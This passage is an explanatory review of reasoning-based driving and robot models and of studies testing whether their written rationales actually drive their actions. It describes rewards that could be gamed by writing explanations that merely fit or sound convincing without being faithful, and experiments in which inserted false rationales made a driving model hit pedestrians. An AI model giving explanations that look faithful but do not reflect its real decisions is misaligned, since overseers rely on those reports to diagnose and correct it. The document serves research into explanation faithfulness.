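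The consistency reward is simpler. A program converts the planned trajectory into movements such as "strong decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the rationale, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't find a recognised decision in the text.

A reward for matching the text to the planned manoeuvre does not check the reason given. If the car brakes, "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" both get a reward of 1, even on an empty road. The model can also get the reward either by planning what it wrote or by learning to write what it was going to plan anyway. In the second case, the text would predict the manoeuvre well, which a passenger might find useful, but it would not have caused the manoeuvre.

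The last part of the reward covers the distance from the human trajectory, collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration. NVIDIA tested combinations of the rewards on a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with 0.5 billion parameters. The average displacement error (ADE) here is calculated from the model's most likely trajectory, so it is larger than the best-of-six figures above.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
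|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only good reasoning raised the grade by 45% but made the text a worse match for the driving. A reader who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it much improved. Adding the consistency reward raised the match to 0.85, 37% above the fine-tuned model.

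The trajectories also became more accurate, so the model did more than adjust its text to fit its old plans. In NVIDIA's stop-sign example, the fine-tuned model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its planned trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. After RL, the car stopped and then drove on. Reasoning-action consistency did improve, although the 0.85 figure comes from the same kind of comparison that the model was trained to satisfy.

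NVIDIA kept the discrete trajectory tokens partly because they make RL easier, but the action expert generates the trajectory the car follows. Anything the vision-language model learns from the reward therefore has to reach the expert through the stored keys and values.

### Which public models had reinforcement learning

NVIDIA released the SFT weights for Alpamayo-R1 on 3 December 2025 and renamed the model Alpamayo 1 a month later. The release included code for the RL stage but not the RL-trained weights, which is why later studies describe the public model as SFT only. The public model was never trained with the consistency reward, so the 0.85 in the table doesn't apply to it.

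| Model | Public weights or announcement | Parameters | RL post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly R1) | December 2025 | 10 billion | No |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | Yes, in closed loop |

NVIDIA lists RL post-training in the model card for the second release, *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), and in its announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super. But RL can reward very different things. NVIDIA suggests rewards for progress, lane keeping, comfort and avoiding collisions in its instructions for training Alpamayo models in a simulator. A model could earn more of all these rewards without its text becoming any more consistent with its driving.

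A separate benchmark tests the models' written reasoning about unusual driving scenes. NVIDIA reports scores of 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scores 0.502. GPT-5.5 has no part in controlling the car, so a model can score well just by giving a good account of the scene, as an onlooker could.

In a technical post on Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA recommends using the model's rationales to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. If the rationale omits a pedestrian and the car fails to brake, an engineer would suspect perception. But the action expert also has its own access to the images, so it may have received the information that the rationale left out. The diagnosis is only reliable if the trajectory depends on the rationale. Researchers have since tested this by editing the rationale and by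 changing the scene.

### Whether the car still writes on board

Generating the reasoning text takes up most of Alpamayo-R1's computing time. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 99 milliseconds to go from camera images to a trajectory, just inside the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA treats as the usual limit for driving. Forty tokens of reasoning took 70 milliseconds, and the action expert, set to five steps, took less than nine. Without the reasoning, the whole process took 29 milliseconds. Generating the trajectory as discrete tokens would have added over 200 milliseconds, which is a strong practical reason to use a separate action expert.

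NVIDIA drove a test car through city streets with Alpamayo-R1, without human intervention, but it describes the larger public models as teachers that run in data centres. Developers use them to train a smaller student model for the car. Alpamayo 2 Super can write a rationale for a recorded drive, but if a student was driving, the rationale comes from a different network than the one that made the decisions. An engineer can use it to learn what the teacher would have done and why that might have been sensible.

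Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA announced on 10 November 2026, is small enough to run in the car, on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor computer. Like its predecessors, it combines a reasoning model with an action expert. The reasoning model has 2 billion parameters. It can still write Chain of Causation text on board, but only does so when needed, to save time and computing power in routine driving. An AI-generated summary on the announcement page puts the delay from image to trajectory at 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 metres.

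Edge gets part of its speed from DFlash2, a faster way of generating text. DFlash2 is the successor to a method that z-lab's *Alpamayo 1 (R1) — DFlash draft* describes for the original model. A small network proposes several tokens at once, and the full model checks the block in a single pass. The original method doesn't change the probabilities of the full model's text, so it speeds up the rationale without reducing its quality.

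To save time, *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces the sentences of a rationale with two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A right turn near a pedestrian might become RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. The planner takes these tokens as input along with the scene. They are quick to generate and leave little doubt about the intended manoeuvre, but they work better as commands to the planner than as explanations to a person, because a token such as HAZARD_YIELD doesn't identify the hazard.

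NVIDIA trained Edge's driving in closed loop, which improved its simulated performance by 48.9% over the best version without that training. It also used AlpaJudge, a model calibrated to human judgements, to grade rationales, choose training examples and provide rewards. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility, so these rewards may make Edge's rationales more convincing without making them more faithful.

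Edge writes a rationale only when needed, so if it classifies a dangerous scene as routine, it may brake too late and leave crash investigators with no rationale. A rationale generated afterwards would come from a different computation than the one that chose the manoeuvre, as it would for the text-free robot policies.

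## Reflection modules that review plans and failures in words

A reflection written after a crash can affect only later drives, and only if the system reads it before acting again. Developers have placed the review at three different points. In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), it happens during the task, so the robot can change its plan after each step. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) and *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), a language model reviews an attempt after it fails. In *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the driving model CF-VLA learns to review its plan before the car carries it out.

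| System | What it reviews | Feedback | Text | Effect on the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | The latest step of a task | Success detectors, lists of objects, remarks from people | The next step of the plan | The robot retries or switches to another skill |
| Reflexion | A whole failed attempt | A success-or-failure signal | A short lesson | The agent has the lesson in its prompt when it tries again |
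| REFLECT | The log of a failed attempt | Images, depth, sound and the robot's state | The cause and time of the failure | A planner uses the explanation to write a new plan |
| CF-VLA | A plan not yet carried out | Nothing new, only the camera images and recent motion it already had | A criticism and a corrected plan | The model generates its trajectory from the corrected plan |

### Reviews during a task and after a failure

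In Inner Monologue, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and chooses a trained skill, such as picking up an object, for each one. After each skill, a detector adds a line to the model's prompt about whether the skill worked, and another source lists the objects in view. The model then chooses the next skill.

Huang and colleagues tried this on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. In some of the 120 trials, a person deliberately made a skill fail. A planner without feedback completed 30.8% of the tasks, and the full system completed 60.4%. On disturbed tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, the full system succeeded in 75% of trials and the planner without feedback in none. People supplied the lists of objects in this experiment, and a vision model might not have done so as well.

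The planner didn't always use the feedback, and sometimes chose skills for objects that weren't there. Its monologue covers only the choice of skill, because separate policies move the arm. If an object slips, the text may record a failed pick-up but can't explain why the gripper closed where it did.

Reflexion reviews whole attempts at a task. One language model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a lesson based on the record and the score. The agent's weights don't change. Shinn and colleagues tested it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, with the last three lessons in the agent's prompt. A simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that could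 retry but got no lessons stopped improving after about six attempts. It often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, an error that the lessons almost eliminated.

On a question-answering task, Shinn and colleagues found that a written reflection improved performance by 8 percentage points more than the raw record of the previous attempt did. On that task, at least, the reflection did more than remind the agent of what had happened.

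REFLECT turns a robot's images, depth readings and sound into timed notes about objects, their positions and events such as something dropping. GPT-4 then checks the robot's subgoals one at a time, and when it finds a failed one, it uses the earlier notes to explain the failure. In one simulated task, the robot tried to put a pot on a stove burner at 00:44, but its gripper was empty. GPT-4 traced the failure to 00:36, when the robot dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

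Liu and colleagues collected 100 simulated failures and 30 on a real arm. Human judges accepted an explanation if it was correct and informative.

| Type of failure | Accepted explanations, simulation | Accepted explanations, real arm | Successful new plans, simulation | Same, without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 88.4% | 68.8% | 79.1% | 41.9% |
| Faulty plan | 84.2% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 56.1% |

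The simulator identified the objects present for REFLECT, but on the real arm the software had to recognise them itself. Without sound, the real-arm figure for faulty execution fell from 68.8% to 50%.

### One crash in DiLu, from mistake to memory

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to driving on a simulated four-lane motorway. Once per simulated second, a program writes a text description of the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars. GPT-3.5, the reasoning module, receives this description and a few similar past cases, reasons step by step, and picks one of five actions: accelerate, keep speed, slow down, or move one lane left or right. If the car drives for 30 seconds without a collision, DiLu stores some of the decisions as good examples. If it crashes, GPT-4 acts as the reflection module.

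In one published case, DiLu's car was travelling at 19.34 metres per second. Car 128 was about 51 metres ahead in the same lane and slightly slower. Car 408 was in the lane to the right, 0.34 metres further along the road and travelling at 17.82 metres per second. GPT-3.5 rejected both accelerating and keeping the same speed because of the risk of hitting car 128. It described the distance to car 408 as appropriate, then moved right and hit that car.

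GPT-4 received the scene description and GPT-3.5's faulty reasoning. It wrote an analysis of the error, a corrected chain of reasoning and a lesson for the future. The corrected reasoning works out the distance to car 408, which GPT-3.5 had never calculated, and divides it by the difference in speed:

(481.25 − 480.91) / (19.34 − 17.82) = 0.34 / 1.52 ≈ 0.22 seconds

GPT-4 judged this too short for a lane change and chose to slow down.

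The new decision is sensible, but the reason for it is not quite right. Two cars whose positions differ by 0.34 metres are side by side, so moving right would cause a collision whatever their speeds. If car 408 had been travelling at the same speed as DiLu's car, the calculated time to collision would have been infinite, and a model that relied on this calculation might have changed lanes.

To store the case, DiLu converts its scene description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and attaches the corrected reasoning and decision. On later drives, it converts each new scene description the same way and looks for the nearest stored vectors. If a new scene resembles the one before the crash, GPT-3.5's prompt will include the old description with the corrected reasoning and decision as an example to follow, but not the original mistake.

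Without stored cases, DiLu's median drive ended in a crash in under five seconds. With 40 cases in memory and five of them in each prompt, it completed almost every drive. To find out which cases helped, Wen and colleagues started with a memory of 20 and added new ones. Six corrected mistakes raised the median drive from 10 to 21.5 seconds, and twelve successful decisions raised it to 24.5. Adding both kinds also gave 24.5 seconds, so the corrections added little to a memory that already contained the successes.

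DiLu needed five to ten seconds for each decision, far too long for a real car. It also made mistakes in its written reasoning that didn't lead to a crash. In another published case, GPT-3.5 treated 29.55 metres as more than its preferred following distance of 30 metres. Because DiLu reflects only after a dangerous outcome, it could store a lucky decision like this one as a good example.

### How Counterfactual VLA revises a plan

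CF-VLA can review and correct a driving plan before acting on it. It first writes a high-level plan for the next 6.4 seconds, with separate entries for speed, turning and lane, each divided into time intervals. If the next word it writes is "Action", it goes straight to the trajectory. If the word is "Thinking", it writes a short paragraph about what is wrong with the plan, then a corrected plan, then the trajectory.

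In one example, the car is stopped at an intersection while a pedestrian finishes crossing and other cars queue ahead. The first plan is to accelerate for 1.8 seconds and then keep that speed. In its reflection, the model mentions the pedestrian and a yield sign and recommends slowing down briefly. The corrected plan ends the acceleration at 1.5 seconds and adds a deceleration between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds. The human driver in the recording also sped up and then slowed to join the queue.

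The model describes only in words what would happen under the first plan. It doesn't simulate the plan, and its training doesn't check whether the description is accurate.

Peng and colleagues built the training examples from the model's own mistakes. They took a version that wrote high-level plans but never reflected, and ran it twice on each recorded scene. The first time, it used its own plan. The second time, they gave it a plan derived from what the human driver did. They measured the error by the best of six trajectories, as NVIDIA did for Alpamayo-R1, and kept a scene if it met two conditions:

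error with human's plan < error with own plan

error with own plan > 0.5 metres

In these scenes, the plan was at least part of the problem, because the model drove better with a different one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then received the video and both plans and wrote up to 80 words on why the first plan was worse and how to change it. This produced about 200,000 examples.

The larger model had access to the plan the human had followed, but its prompt did not allow it to hint at this. It had to justify that plan using only visible cues, as if it had found the problem by looking at the road. Gemini's labels for ECoT also justified an answer that was already known. CF-VLA learns to write the same kind of justification, but it has no human plan to justify when it drives.

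The resulting arguments can be convincing but wrong. In one recorded scene, another car had cut in ahead at an intersection, and the human driver waited for it and moved off after about 4.5 seconds. CF-VLA's first plan was similar, with a 3.1-second wait before going. Its reflection then included the argument that accelerating would mean ignoring the red light, and the plan changed to waiting for the full 6.4 seconds. In another scene, the reflection replaced a sound plan to stay in lane with an unnecessary lane change, with the stated reason that the left lane looked less congested.

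### How much of the gain comes from reflecting

In open-loop tests on recorded drives, Peng and colleagues report that CF-VLA had up to 17.6% lower trajectory error and 20.5% fewer collisions than a model that outputs only trajectories. A fairer comparison is with the model that writes high-level plans but doesn't reflect, and there CF-VLA's error was about 9% lower and its collision rate 13 to 15% lower.

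Further tests help separate the effect of reflecting from that of the extra training. None of the models below received route information.

| Model | Error, best of six trajectories | Error, average of all six | Scenes with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m | None |
| High-level plan | 0.841 m | 1.622 m | None |
| High-level plan, extra training on the difficult scenes | 0.791 m | 1.504 m | None |
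| CF-VLA, reflection switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m | None |
| CF-VLA, reflecting when it chooses | 0.765 m | 1.561 m | 14.8% |
| CF-VLA, reflecting every time | 0.932 m | 2.114 m | 100% |

CF-VLA kept about two-thirds of its improvement over the plan-only model when reflection was switched off. The third model in the table matched that result without being trained on reflections, so most of the gain probably came from training on difficult scenes. By contrast, the robot policies that Chen and colleagues studied did need rationales during training.

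Reflecting at run time reduced the best-of-six error by another 3%, but it made the six trajectories worse on average. Reflection may make the trajectories more varied, which would improve the best one but worsen the others. A second round of training reduced the average error to 1.503 metres and the share of scenes with reflection to 8.3%.

CF-VLA reflected most often in scenes where its errors were large, such as turns, lane changes and encounters with pedestrians. When the model selected which scenes to reflect on, the overlap between its plans and the human drivers' plans rose slightly, from 0.915 to 0.921, but when the researchers forced it to reflect on every scene, the overlap fell from 0.913 to 0.857 because it changed plans that had been fine. Tang and colleagues also recommend reserving reflection for risky scenes, mainly because it takes time.

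The high-level plan has a strong effect on the trajectory. When Peng and colleagues gave the plan-only model the human's plan, its best-of-six error fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. They didn't run a similar test on the reflection paragraph, such as swapping in one about a different hazard to see whether the corrected plan changed.

### Scoring the stated cause against the true one

Researchers need to know a failure's cause to check whether an explanation of it is correct, so they usually create the failures themselves. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered successful robot demonstrations to make a dataset of about 36,000 examples with written reasoning, then trained a separate model on it to check a robot's work. *RoboFAC* (2025) includes examples in which a model trained on failures explains them correctly and GPT-4o does not. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model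 for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise its verdict and explanation over several rounds. They used mostly success-or-failure labels because written explanations are expensive to collect.

A robot may not recover from a failure even when the explanation of it is correct. According to *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), written advice is of limited use because current vision-language-action (VLA) models don't follow instructions reliably.

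Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, criticise earlier work for often scoring explanations by their similarity to a reference answer and for using mostly single-arm failures with visible causes. Two studies from autumn 2026 instead compared the stated cause with the one the simulator had recorded.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated robot arm drop objects by weakening its grip or making the objects heavier or more slippery. In other runs, the robot couldn't find its target because the target was hidden or missing, the robot didn't know the target's name, or the light was dim. They first trained classifiers to find out which sensor data could identify the cause of each failure. For dropped objects, classifiers using force measurements identified the cause 98.6% of the time, while the best image classifier was right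 54.5% of the time, compared with about 35% by chance. When the robot couldn't find its target, classifiers using images identified the cause 91% of the time.

Six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters then had to name the cause from images. None beat always guessing the most common cause, even when the images contained the answer. Some of their answers depended mainly on the layout of the question. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models' stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. Four of the six models beat the guessing strategy once they received the force data as ten lines of text, so missing sensor data explains part of the problem.

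Pathak and Krishna also calculated how accurate a diagnosis must be before a robot should act on it. They assumed that a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair costs 11 including the later correct one, and a question to a person costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, the expected costs are:

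acting at once: 11 − 10p

asking first: 6 − 1.5p

Asking is the better choice when p is below about 0.59. The models didn't follow this rule, and they didn't ask less often when the penalty for asking rose. When they did ask, answers from a scripted stand-in for the person raised their accuracy to 70–81%.

Larger commercial models have done better in a different setting. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) reports tests on flying and wheeled robots. Asking a model about possible hazards every four seconds produced 30 to 40 candidates in a 40-second run, and fewer than 5% were right. When the system first isolated the moment of the disturbance and asked only about that, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the true cause always came first in its list. By then the system had already done most of the work of finding the failure, and cameras may have captured these causes better than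 they capture a weak grip.

Sensor recordings can't reveal every cause of a failure. Bonin and colleagues simulated two robot arms opening a locked door. One arm turns a key, and the other has to push hard enough while the key is turned. If the key is turned late, the door stays shut however hard the other arm pushes, so the sensors can't show whether the push was strong enough. A robot that repaired a single named cause fixed 211 of 386 such failures within two tries. Another robot first corrected either the timing or the force, and corrected both if the door still didn't open. It fixed 297, as many as a robot that knew the true cause. For these failures, the most honest explanation would leave open whether the push was also too weak.

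### Diagnosing a failure and reporting one's own reasons

A correct explanation of a failure may not describe why the robot acted as it did. In REFLECT's simulated failures, the researchers inserted the faults by hand, and a person controlled the real arm remotely. GPT-4 could be right that the pot fell at 00:36, but no robot policy caused the drop.

In DiLu, GPT-4 explained a decision that GPT-3.5 had made. GPT-4 could see GPT-3.5's written reasoning but not the computation behind it, and it found that the text lacked a distance calculation. We can't tell from GPT-4's review whether GPT-3.5 changed lanes because of that omission or because it was copying a lane change from one of the stored cases in its prompt.

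CF-VLA's reflections don't explain why it proposed its first plan, even though the same network plans and reflects. The network learned to reflect from another model's arguments for the human driver's plan, and those arguments cover only what is wrong with the first plan. If CF-VLA first plans to accelerate towards a pedestrian, its reflection may give good reasons to slow down, but it won't reveal what led the network to plan the acceleration.

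A model's answer can also omit information that is present in its internal activity. Bonin and colleagues showed the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL two images from each attempt at the door and asked whether a particular hand had been late. They scored the answers by how often the model rated an attempt with a late hand above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the key hand, the score ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on the wording of the question. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity scored about 0.98 for either hand.

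An advantage of reflection modules is that engineers can inspect a stored reflection in a way they cannot inspect the network's activity. They can look up which cases DiLu retrieved before a decision, correct a bad one, such as the faulty time-to-collision argument, or delete it and run the same scene again. If the decision changes consistently, the stored case influenced it. Reflexion, REFLECT and DiLu each ran a broad test of this kind by comparing behaviour with and without reflections, and in all three the reflections improved later behaviour. These tests concern only the later decisions, so a stored case may help explain why DiLu slows down today, but not why it changed lanes before the crash.

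These comparisons also don't show whether the stated reasons matter. Deleting a case from DiLu removes both the reasoning and the decision, and GPT-3.5 may have been using only the decision. A more precise test would keep "decelerate" in the stored case but replace the reasoning with an irrelevant argument, as researchers have done when editing rationales. If DiLu then drove just as well, the reasoning would have been unnecessary. This is plausible, since Nguyen and colleagues could slow ORION with shuffled words.

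## Tests that edit the rationale and measure the action

Researchers test whether a rationale affects an action by pausing the policy after it generates the rationale, replacing the text, and letting the policy finish. For example, a car's model might generate "slow down for the pedestrian" at a crossing and plan to brake. The experimenter changes the sentence to "the road is clear, so keep going", keeps the camera images, the car's speed and the navigation instruction the same, and has the model plan its trajectory again. If the model no longer plans to brake, the rationale affected the plan.

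Both runs also need the same random noise, because Alpamayo's action expert starts from noise and can produce two different trajectories from the same images and text.

### Controls for the insertion and the wording

Inserting a rationale can change a policy's actions even when the text is the policy's own. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the method for inserting rationales into the robot policy DeepThinkVLA accidentally doubled the markers around the text. Reinserting the policy's own rationale in one test scene changed the first movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest component. A reader could mistake such a change for an effect of the text's meaning.

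Nguyen and colleagues at Uber checked for this by reinserting each driving model's own text before trying any other text. The Alpamayo models planned exactly the same trajectories, and ORION's trajectories moved by less than 2 millimetres over three seconds.

Networks also react to wording. "Brake for the pedestrian" and "slow down because someone is crossing" call for the same manoeuvre but may lead to slightly different trajectories. Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase of the same rationale:

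Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here, d is the average distance between the trajectory the model plans from the changed text and the one it plans from its own text.

Suppose replacing the original sentence with "the road is clear, so keep going" moves the planned trajectory by 0.9 metres on average, and replacing it with a paraphrase moves the trajectory by 0.3 metres. Then Δ is 0.6 metres, which we can attribute to the change in meaning. If the paraphrase had also moved the trajectory by 0.9 metres, Δ would be zero, and the model would be reacting to any change in wording.

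Δ has no direction, so a car that sped up when given the text "stop" could get the same Δ as one that stopped. A large Δ is evidence that the meaning of the text matters, but we need to check the trajectory to see whether the car did what the text called for.

### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

*VLADriveBench*, which Uber published in June 2026, combines these edits with scores for how well the text fits the scene and the driving. Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION and two Alpamayo models on simulated roads that each had one thing to react to, such as a pedestrian or a red light. Their language-model labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 rationales.

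The text counted as matching the driving if the intention it stated was compatible with the planned change in speed. Each metre of road had equal weight, so a long wait at a light couldn't dominate the result. The table gives some of the scores.

| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pedestrian in its lane, 10–20 m away | 25% | 75% | 76% |
| Mentions something that isn't there, same situation | 60% | 20% | 18% |
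| Gives the right colour for a red light under 10 m away, if it mentions the light | 54% | 72% | 87% |
| Text matches planned speed, crossing pedestrian under 10 m away | 92% | 40% | 47% |
| Text matches planned speed, stopped car in its lane 10–20 m away | 92% | 64% | 13% |

ORION's text was the least accurate about the scene but matched the driving best. The researchers read 126 of its rationales and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with under 0.2% for Alpamayo. The Alpamayo models scored lower on matching partly because, once they had slowed to 2 to 4 metres per second, they planned to hold their speed in all but one of about 4,500 cases, regardless of the action given in the text.

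The braking rationale that slowed ORION on an empty road worked almost as well with its words shuffled. The original text advised the car to maintain its speed and stay in its lane, not to brake. Yet ORION's explanations would have seemed the most trustworthy if judged only by how well they matched its actions.

Texts that called for braking made ORION plan to drive farther instead. In nine runs on the same road, a false report of a pedestrian blocking the lane lengthened its planned distance by 0.19 metres, and a false report of a red light lengthened it by 0.22 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues let ORION drive with these texts, its average speed rose from about 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

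At many steps, changing ORION's description of the scene altered the braking effect, even though the description mostly covers the weather and the state of the road. Changing its answers about the important objects and the right action made no difference. The description always contained the word "depicts", so the researchers tried repeating that word by itself. Three copies per answer made the car plan to go faster, while 150 shortened its planned distance by 3.7 metres.

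An experimenter who had inserted only the original rationale and seen the car slow down could easily have concluded that ORION's actions depend on its rationales.

### Alpamayo 1.5 reacts to false reports

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Alpamayo 1.5, on empty roads. They inserted one sentence in the model's usual style, such as one calling for a stop because a stationary car was blocking the lane. The first two columns show how the sentence changed the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds. For the last column, they inserted the sentence at every step as the car drove.

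| Inserted text | Planned distance, city road | Planned distance, suburban road | Distance driven after 5.9 s, city road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 | 0 | −0.6 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.233 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.334 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.328 m | −20.1 m |

All the planned distances changed in the direction the text called for. The effects on a single plan are small, but they add up in closed loop because each new plan starts from a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds, the false car had shortened Alpamayo 1.5's drive by about a third of the route. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is 17.1 to 23.0 metres, so chance is an implausible explanation even with seven runs. The closed-loop changes for the model's own text and for "accelerate" were too small to distinguish from zero.

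The researchers then put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting the claim that the road was clear. The car had stopped every time when it used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

With only four runs per condition, four crashes out of four are compatible with a true crash rate as low as 40%, and the results for the two pedestrian positions differ by a single run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see but not when it fills the view. The contrast between the pedestrians and the car supports this, but finding the threshold would take many more runs with obstacles of different sizes.

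CARLA's images also differ from the real camera footage on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo. A model that has trouble interpreting the images may rely more on its text, so the researchers treat these effect sizes as upper limits. Alpamayo 1.5 did have this trouble on the suburban road, where it got stuck in all four attempts while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted the instruction to accelerate, it finished the road every time.

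Alpamayo-R1, whose public version had no RL post-training, responded in the same directions but more weakly. A false car in its rationale shortened its planned distance by 0.066 metres, a sixth of the effect on Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to RL, but they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

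### Five edits to four models

In the KAIST study, which appeared in October 2026, Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION and the same two Alpamayo models in open loop on recorded real drives. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's own PhysicalAI-AV dataset, which has the kind of images Alpamayo is designed for.

The researchers edited each rationale in five ways. Two edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with dots of the same length. The other three changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), reversing it with a fixed template, or substituting a decision from another scene. The researchers also blanked the cameras to see how far each model's trajectory would move without images. The table shows Δ in metres for the edits and the plain distance for the blanked cameras.

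| Change | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | ORION, DriveLM | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.450 | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Dots | 0.393 | 0.440 | 0.194 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.196 | 0.261 | −0.018 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision reversed by template | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
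| Cameras blanked | 2.37 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Deleting AutoVLA's and ORION's text or replacing it with dots moved their trajectories by 15.65% of the camera effect on average, compared with 3.26% for changing the decision in the text. When the language model rewrote ORION's decision, the trajectory moved no more than it did for a paraphrase. This agrees with Uber's finding that ORION uses its text but not the text's meaning. Only one of the three changed decisions had a strong effect on Alpamayo-R1.

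All three changed Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory, by 14.48 to 19.46% of the camera effect. But deleting the rationale changed the trajectory barely more than paraphrasing it did. The model can apparently plan much the same trajectory without a rationale, even though a wrong one alters its path. In ordinary driving, then, the rationale may often repeat a decision that the action expert could reach from the images.

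Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited rationales with the trajectories that followed. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side it had stated, left or right, in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, although changing the stated decision barely changed the trajectory. Like ORION's, its trajectories match its text but depend little on what the text means.

Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side stated in its rationale in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is close to chance. That is worrying for a passenger reading the rationale, but the test may be too strict because it uses only the end of the trajectory, and many Alpamayo rationales describe a small nudge within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car could nudge left around a parked truck and still end up to the right of where it started.

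The last experiment changed the images instead of the text. The researchers picked an object named in the model's rationale, such as a stopped truck, and used image-editing software to erase it along with its shadow and reflections. They then ran the model again from the start. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

In all these cases, the new rationale no longer mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence of grounding. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new rationale. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, its rationale was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples but no rate, so we can't tell how common this mismatch is.

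### Strong or weak influence in Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled in the models they tested. In metres, the two studies are closer than this suggests. In Uber's test, a false car shortened the two-second plan by 0.39 metres. If the car kept up the same extra braking, the gap would grow with the square of the time. Over the full 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans, it would reach

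0.39 × (6.4 / 2)² ≈ 4 metres

In the KAIST study, changing the decision in the rationale moved the end of the trajectory by 1.6 to 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing did. That is roughly half as much, and not all of the edits concerned braking.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group judged the effect of editing the rationale. KAIST called the effect "weak" because it was less than a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. But a model without images can't see the road or the traffic, so we shouldn't expect a sentence about one decision to matter nearly as much. Uber judged the effect by its consistency across runs and its total over a drive. An effect can be very consistent and still be small in any single plan.

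The scenes also differed. On Uber's empty roads, nothing in view gave the car a reason to speed up or slow down, so the images did little to counteract the edited text. In KAIST's recorded drives, the model's original decision usually had some basis in the images, which made it harder for the edited text to change. The images were familiar to Alpamayo in the KAIST study but not in Uber's. KAIST also subtracted the effect of a paraphrase and Uber didn't, although Uber's opposite results for "accelerate" and "stop" would be hard to explain by sensitivity to wording alone.

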